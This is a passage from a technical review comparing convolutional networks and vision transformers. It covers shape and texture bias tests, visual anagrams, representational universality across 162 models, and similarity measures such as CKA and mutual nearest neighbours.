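The complaint about backgrounds has experimental support. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 models on cue-conflict images with the background texture removed. Shape bias rose substantially across a wide range of models, by about as much as training on stylised images had raised it on the original test.

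In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people identified the shape in 78% of trials but the texture in only 42%. Another problem is that shape bias is a ratio. A model that gives 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same 80% shape bias as one that gives 80% and 20%, even though the second is far better at recognising both.

To avoid the ratio, Kim and colleagues made separate images for each cue: white contours on a black background for shape, and rearranged patches from inside an object for texture. They score a network by finding where it ranks the correct label among all possible labels and averaging 1/rank across images, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. One strong form of adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's shape bias on the old test from 22% to 74%, but its shape score on the new images fell from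 0.56 to 0.43. The rise in shape bias therefore came at least partly from the network using texture less.

Kim and colleagues decline to compare CNNs with ViTs directly, because their CNNs were trained with only random cropping, while the transformers were also trained with augmentations that mix or mask images. In their appendix, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape, compared with 0.72 and 0.75 for the ViTs. But eight ResNet-50s trained with mixed augmentations scored between about 0.74 and 0.85, with ImageNet accuracy similar to that of the ViTs. The training recipes still weren't identical, so these figures can't be used to rank the two architectures, but they show that a ViT's advantage over a standard ResNet on this test is no larger than the effect of retraining the ResNet.

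Comparisons within each family are fairer. Among the transformers, CMT, a hybrid that adds convolutions to self-attention, had the highest shape score, 0.89. Among the CNNs, shape scores rose with the size of the receptive field, from 0.05 for BagNet-9 to 0.24 for a version with a 33-pixel receptive field. A network that processes images locally can evidently still recognise shape if it also combines information over a wide area.

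### Removing cues instead of opposing them

Burgert and colleagues instead removed or reduced one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They removed shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 images from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

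| | Parameters (millions) | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 26 | 83 | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 26 | 94 | 62 | 87 |
| ConvNeXt | 29 | 94 | 61 | 91 |
| EfficientNet | 30 | 87 | 24 | 89 |
| MobileNetV3 | 5 | 80 | 22 | 76 |
| ViT | 87 | 93 | 64 | 92 |
| Swin | 88 | 92 | 71 | 91 |
| CLIP ViT | 87 | 96 | 76 | 95 |
| Humans | – | 97 | 76 | 98 |

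The 6 × 6 shuffle preserves the texture inside each piece, yet the standard ResNet-50 keeps only 28% of its accuracy. If it recognised objects mainly by texture, it should have kept much more. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel.

That conclusion needs some caution because the alterations are not equally strong. By the study's measures, the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. The drops to 80% and 28% therefore don't show the relative importance of the two cues. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, and some modern augmentations have similar effects. Part of the improvement from a modern recipe may therefore come from training on similarly disrupted images.

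The training recipe matters most for the comparison between architectures. It raises the ResNet-50's score on the 6 × 6 shuffle by 34 points, to within two points of a ViT more than three times its size. Swin, which is as large as the ViT, does better still. EfficientNet and MobileNet stay below 25%, which Burgert and colleagues take as a sign that improved training is not enough and that architecture or capacity may still play a role. However, convolution alone can't explain these low scores, because ConvNeXt and the retrained ResNet are also CNNs and do far better.

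### Recognising the arrangement of parts

Doshi and colleagues tested directly whether a network can recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts, which shape bias and shuffling tests do not. They used pairs of generated images made from the same 16 square pieces. For instance, the pieces form a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed for about 1% of pairs.

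The test has only 72 pairs. A ResNet-50 succeeded on 12 of them (16.7%) and a ViT trained with labels on 17 (23.6%). SigLIP, a ViT of the same size trained to match images to captions, reached 77.8%, although its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower than that of the label-trained ViT. DINOv2, which learned from images alone, reached 61.1%, so language isn't necessary for a high score. These gaps between ViTs are much larger than the gap between the ResNet and the label-trained ViT, though the models also differ in training data.

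BagNets, which use image patches at most 33 pixels wide, scored no more than 5.5%, so a network can't solve the task from local detail alone. Training on stylised images, which greatly raises shape bias, had little or no effect on scores on the task.

Global attention lets a network compare distant patches, but training determines how much the network does so. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one layer of DINOv2 at a time, so that each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away. Doing this in the middle layers sharply reduced the score, while blocking the nearby patches and leaving the distant ones had little effect. The ViT trained with labels has the same kind of attention but relied less on distant patches.

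The hidden layers differ in a similar way. ResNet-50 represented two images made from the same pieces as more alike than two images of the same animal, all the way to the last layer. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, a large ViT trained with captions, two images of the same animal were more alike, and by the end sharing pieces made almost no difference. The two networks differ in size, data and objective as well as architecture, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the reversal.

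All the top scorers on the anagram test are ViTs trained with captions or without labels, so the test doesn't show whether a CNN trained the same way would match them. A 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues hints that it might not. CLIP with a ViT came close to human accuracy on altered images, while CLIP with a ResNet-50 did poorly on most of them. They conclude that the benefit of training with captions depends on the architecture. However, this result measures accuracy rather than reliance on shape, and the two encoders differ in more than their use of convolution or attention.

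## Architecture compared with objective, data and scale

A large collection of models makes it easier to separate architecture from other possible causes of similarity. Researchers can compare models that share an objective and a dataset but differ in architecture, then models that share an architecture but differ in objective, and see which difference has the larger effect.

### Which parts of a representation recur

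Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, did this with 162 models: 99 CNNs, 51 transformers, 9 MLP-Mixers and 3 hybrids. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 from each of 1,854 categories, through every model and recorded the penultimate layer. For each model they computed the similarity of every pair of images,

S(i, j) = exp( −‖z(i) − z(j)‖² / 2σ² )

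where z(i) is the layer's activation for image i and σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. They then approximated these similarities with 50 dimensions, each of which gives every image a weight w of zero or more:

S(i, j) ≈ sum over the 50 dimensions k of w(k, i) · w(k, j)

Two images count as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. One dimension might have high weights for animals, and another for red objects.

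For each pair of models, Mahner and colleagues matched the 50 dimensions of one model one-to-one with the 50 of the other, choosing the pairing with the highest total squared cosine similarity. A dimension's universality is its average match across the other 161 models, corrected so that chance agreement scores 0 and perfect recurrence scores 1. The highest score was 0.54, well below the ceiling set by repeated runs on a single model, which agreed at a median of 0.84.

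To find out what the dimensions contain, the researchers took 1,059 of them and showed online raters the 64 highest-weighted images for each. Raters found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal, 80% reflected a shared object or concept, sometimes combined with a shared appearance. The proportion that reflected appearance alone hardly changed with universality. So the dimensions that the models share mostly group images by kind of object.

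The model-specific dimensions also matter, though, since removing one damaged the approximation of a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one. Some of the uninterpretable dimensions may still be artifacts of the method, which can't recover every kind of feature a network might use.

### What affects recurrence

To look for causes, Mahner and colleagues averaged the 50 scores of each model and compared groups that differed mainly in one respect.

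| What varied | What stayed the same | Models | Effect size | p, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ImageNet-1K classification | 64 | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Type of visual task | ResNet-50, training images | 23 | ω² = 0.60 | < 0.001 |
| Captions, self-supervision or both | ViT, training images | 9 | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Contrastive or other self-supervision | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10 | g = 1.76 | 0.065 |
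| ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K | Architecture family | 12 | g = −0.18 | > 0.99 |

Here ω² estimates the share of the variation between models that is associated with group membership, and g is the difference between two group means, measured in standard deviations.

Architecture had no statistically significant effect, but the 95% interval for ω² runs from −0.02 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with architecture accounting for anywhere from none of the variation to more than a quarter of it. (The estimate can fall below zero because it subtracts the variation expected by chance.) The p-value of 0.33 is corrected for multiple tests. Without the correction, the same statistic, F(3, 60) = 2.54, gives about 0.065. The 34 networks labelled as CNNs include two relatives of MLP-Mixer, gMLP and gMixer, which slightly blurs the contrast.

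A more basic limitation is that the test compares average universality and does not measure whether the dimensions of CNNs recur in ViTs. If CNNs mostly matched other CNNs and transformers mostly matched other transformers, the two averages could still be close. The test could therefore miss a partial divide, though it would probably have detected a complete one. Each CNN has 98 other CNNs in the collection and each transformer has only 50 other transformers, so under a complete divide CNNs would score about twice as high.

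The training objective has the clearest effect in the table. The ResNet-50s in that row all learned from the same images, but for different tasks, such as classifying objects, estimating depth or removing noise. Those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks such as denoising had the least universal. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor accounts for universality, which is fair for the whole collection, where even these classifiers scored below the median. But their evidence for an effect of the objective is much stronger than their evidence for an effect of architecture. However, the tasks they compared differ more than the objectives of most widely used models do.

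Training data made little difference as long as it was varied. Seven ViTs trained to match images to captions from different web collections had scores closer to one another than random sets of seven models did. Among four other models that differed only in their training data, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on diverse objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

### Whether similarities carry over to other images

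Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, draw a firmer conclusion about the training objective, but they measured how consistent the similarities between models are from one dataset to another. They computed CKA between every pair of 64 models on each of 23 image datasets, then correlated the scores from one dataset with those from another. A high correlation means that pairs of models that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other.

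This consistency can be high even when the models have little in common. Suppose three pairs of models have similarity scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on pictures of flowers, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on satellite images. The correlation is 1, although none of the pairs is very similar on the flowers. Universality depends on how much of a model's content also appears in other models. An objective could therefore affect one measure strongly and the other hardly at all, so the two papers' conclusions about its importance can differ without either being wrong.

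Across all models, the correlation averaged 0.76. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between models trained on class labels and models trained on captions. CNNs and transformers did not differ significantly, though comparisons across the two architectures were slightly less consistent than those within one. Models of similar size gave somewhat more consistent results than models of different sizes, but size mattered less than the objective. Objective and data are partly confounded in this collection because only caption-trained models were trained on the largest datasets, and no caption-trained model was trained on ImageNet.

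Ciernik and colleagues also mapped the models so that similar ones lay close together. On the three datasets they plotted, the caption-trained models and most of the self-supervised ones formed distinct clusters, but there was no obvious grouping by architecture or size.

*MOSAIC (2026)* reports a similar ordering for models that analyse microscope images of tissue, with similarity between models following the training objective more consistently than the architecture. The only pure CNN in the study was also the only model trained with labels, so the study provides little evidence about CNNs in particular.

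### Sorting models into families

Other studies show that architecture does leave a recognisable mark. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested whether similarity scores could sort 35 models into six families: supervised CNNs, supervised ViTs, self-supervised versions of each, ConvNeXt and Swin. All had trained on ImageNet-1K, which removes the dataset as an explanation. The group's score for separation is

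d′ = (average similarity within families − average similarity between families) / pooled standard deviation

The same group extended the test from four measures to seven in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2026).

| Measure | What it compares | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | Dissimilarities between pairs of images | 3.95 |
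| Linear CKA | Dot products between pairs of images | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Individual neurons, matched across networks | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Activations after the best rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | Activations after the best linear map | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | Correlated directions, weighted by importance | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | Correlated directions among the strongest | 1.02 |

The strictest measures separate the families best, and the families become harder to tell apart once a measure allows an arbitrary linear map between two networks. This may be because the families hold much the same linearly readable information but arrange it differently, though Wu and colleagues do not rule out that the weaker measures are just less sensitive.

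Families can also have a high d′ without being very different. If similarity averaged 0.95 within families and 0.90 between them, with a standard deviation of 0.0125, d′ would be 4, higher than any score in the table. Models within a family also tend to be closely related. The supervised ViTs, for example, are four versions of one design, so a shared training recipe may account for part of their similarity.

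The families differ in both objective and architecture, so the average score doesn't separate the effects of the two. How the models cluster is more informative. When Wu and colleagues clustered them using all seven measures combined, supervised CNNs and supervised ViTs formed separate clusters. These models shared a dataset and an objective, so the likely causes are architecture and training recipe. But the self-supervised ResNet-50s grouped with self-supervised ViTs rather than with supervised ResNets, so here objective mattered more than architecture. ConvNeXt and Swin grouped with ViTs trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, not with the older CNNs.

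Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, call architecture the primary predictor of similarity. In their comparison, transformers trained with labels, with captions and without labels all formed one cluster, and ResNets formed another, looser one. Because the transformer cluster spans several objectives, it is evidence that architecture affects similarity. However, the CNNs were all ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, some trained only on CIFAR-10 and some not trained at all. None was trained with captions or self-supervision, so the comparison cannot show whether such a CNN would have grouped with the transformers, as the self-supervised ResNets did in Wu and colleagues' clustering.

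### Agreement about categories and agreement about individual images

Some of the disagreement between these studies may come from the images they used. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a winning entry in an ICLR 2026 workshop challenge, argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, and that category agreement dominates when the images span many categories.

A small example shows how strong this can be. Take four dogs and four cars. Both networks have a feature that separates dogs from cars, with values of 3 and −3. Each also has one weaker feature that varies within the categories:

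| | Four dogs | Four cars |
|---|---|---|
| First network's weaker feature | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Second network's weaker feature | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

On all eight images, CKA is 5,184 / 5,248, or 0.99. On the dogs alone, CKA is 0, because the strong feature is constant and so has no effect, and the two weaker features are uncorrelated.

*Dogs aren't Cars* reports that architectures diverge in this way when all the images show dog breeds. On broader image sets, the models with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA, perhaps because small networks can represent little beyond the categories. This fits Mahner and colleagues' finding that the most widely shared dimensions group images by category.

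On datasets limited to one kind of object, Ciernik and colleagues found that similar accuracy was closely linked to similar representations, and they found no pair of accurate models with dissimilar representations. Part of the divergence on dog breeds could therefore reflect how well each model tells the breeds apart.

Shared structure in the inputs can raise CKA even when networks have learned very little. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* compares small transformers with two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a summary forward. Each design was trained on five artificial tasks from eight random starting points. On a task involving nested brackets, an index of convergence was 0.90 between the two recurrent designs but only 0.55 to 0.68 between recurrent networks and transformers. The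 recurrent networks were also much more accurate overall, which may explain part of the gap. CKA between architectures remained moderate even when every model performed near chance, so a moderate score is not evidence of a shared solution. These are not image models, but the same caution applies when CKA is used to compare image models.

### Whether scale brings convergence

If larger models converge, as Huh and colleagues propose, the effect of architecture should shrink with scale. Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's average universality and its number of parameters (0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). This is only weak evidence against the proposal, because universality averages over all the other models, including the weak ones. Large models could be becoming more similar to each other but less similar to small ones.

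Gröger and colleagues' correction for width and depth bears on the measurements behind the proposal. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 images with captions. For agreement on neighbours they used mutual k-nearest neighbours:

mKNN = average over items of (number of shared neighbours among the k nearest) / k

With k = 10 and 1,024 items, unrelated representations would have an mKNN score of about 10 / 1,023, or 0.01, regardless of the networks' width. Before correction, the language model's ability had a correlation of 0.86 with linear CKA and 0.85 with mKNN. After correction, the correlation for CKA fell to 0.45, while the one for mKNN barely changed, to 0.84.

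Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on local neighbourhoods rather than on overall geometry. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute that the convergence is only local. For each model, they joined all the items in a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of connecting links with the smallest total length, and then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also generally rose with model capacity after correction. When they required the links to agree in length as well, the trend flattened. On this account, models converge on which items are related, even between distant groups, but much less on how far apart they are.

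Neither result settles whether CNNs and ViTs converge. Gröger and colleagues break their results down by how the vision models were trained (for example, with labels, captions or self-supervision), not by architecture.

Mahaut and Baroni included a CNN, ConvNeXt, in their comparison of neighbours. They grouped images by simple properties such as edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness. In the early layers of all four of their models, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared one of its groups, against about 15% by chance. In the late layers, this share fell considerably in ConvNeXt and the ViT, both trained on labels, but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT, the transformers trained without labels. The CNN therefore changed in the same way as the transformer with the same objective. This suggests that the objective matters, but the study compared only one model of each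 kind and did not test the effect of scale.

### Equal accuracy and equal representations

CNNs can match ViTs in accuracy at large scale. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained a family of CNNs called NFNets on about four billion labelled images. The best reached 90.4% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, and its initial training took about 110,000 TPU core-hours. A ViT that needed an estimated 120,000 core-hours had reached 90.2%.

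This weakens the idea that convolution limits what a large model can achieve, but Smith and colleagues did not compare the networks' internal representations. Two models that each classify 90% of images correctly must both be right on at least 80% of them, so they must share much information about categories. They can still differ in how they arrange that information and in what else they encode.

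Shkolnikov (2026) used linear probes to estimate how far the fingers in a photograph are bent. Probes on five ViTs with different training objectives each explained around 55% of the variation, yet CKA between two of the models, CLIP and SigLIP 2, was only 0.41. The probes predicted only five numbers per image, which many different representations could support. In a separate comparison of models trained on ImageNet-1K labels, a ConvNeXt explained 41% and a ViT 38%, a much smaller gap than the one between either of them and the five other ViTs. Ciernik and colleagues also found a loose link between performance and similarity on ImageNet, where many pairs of models were highly accurate but had low CKA.
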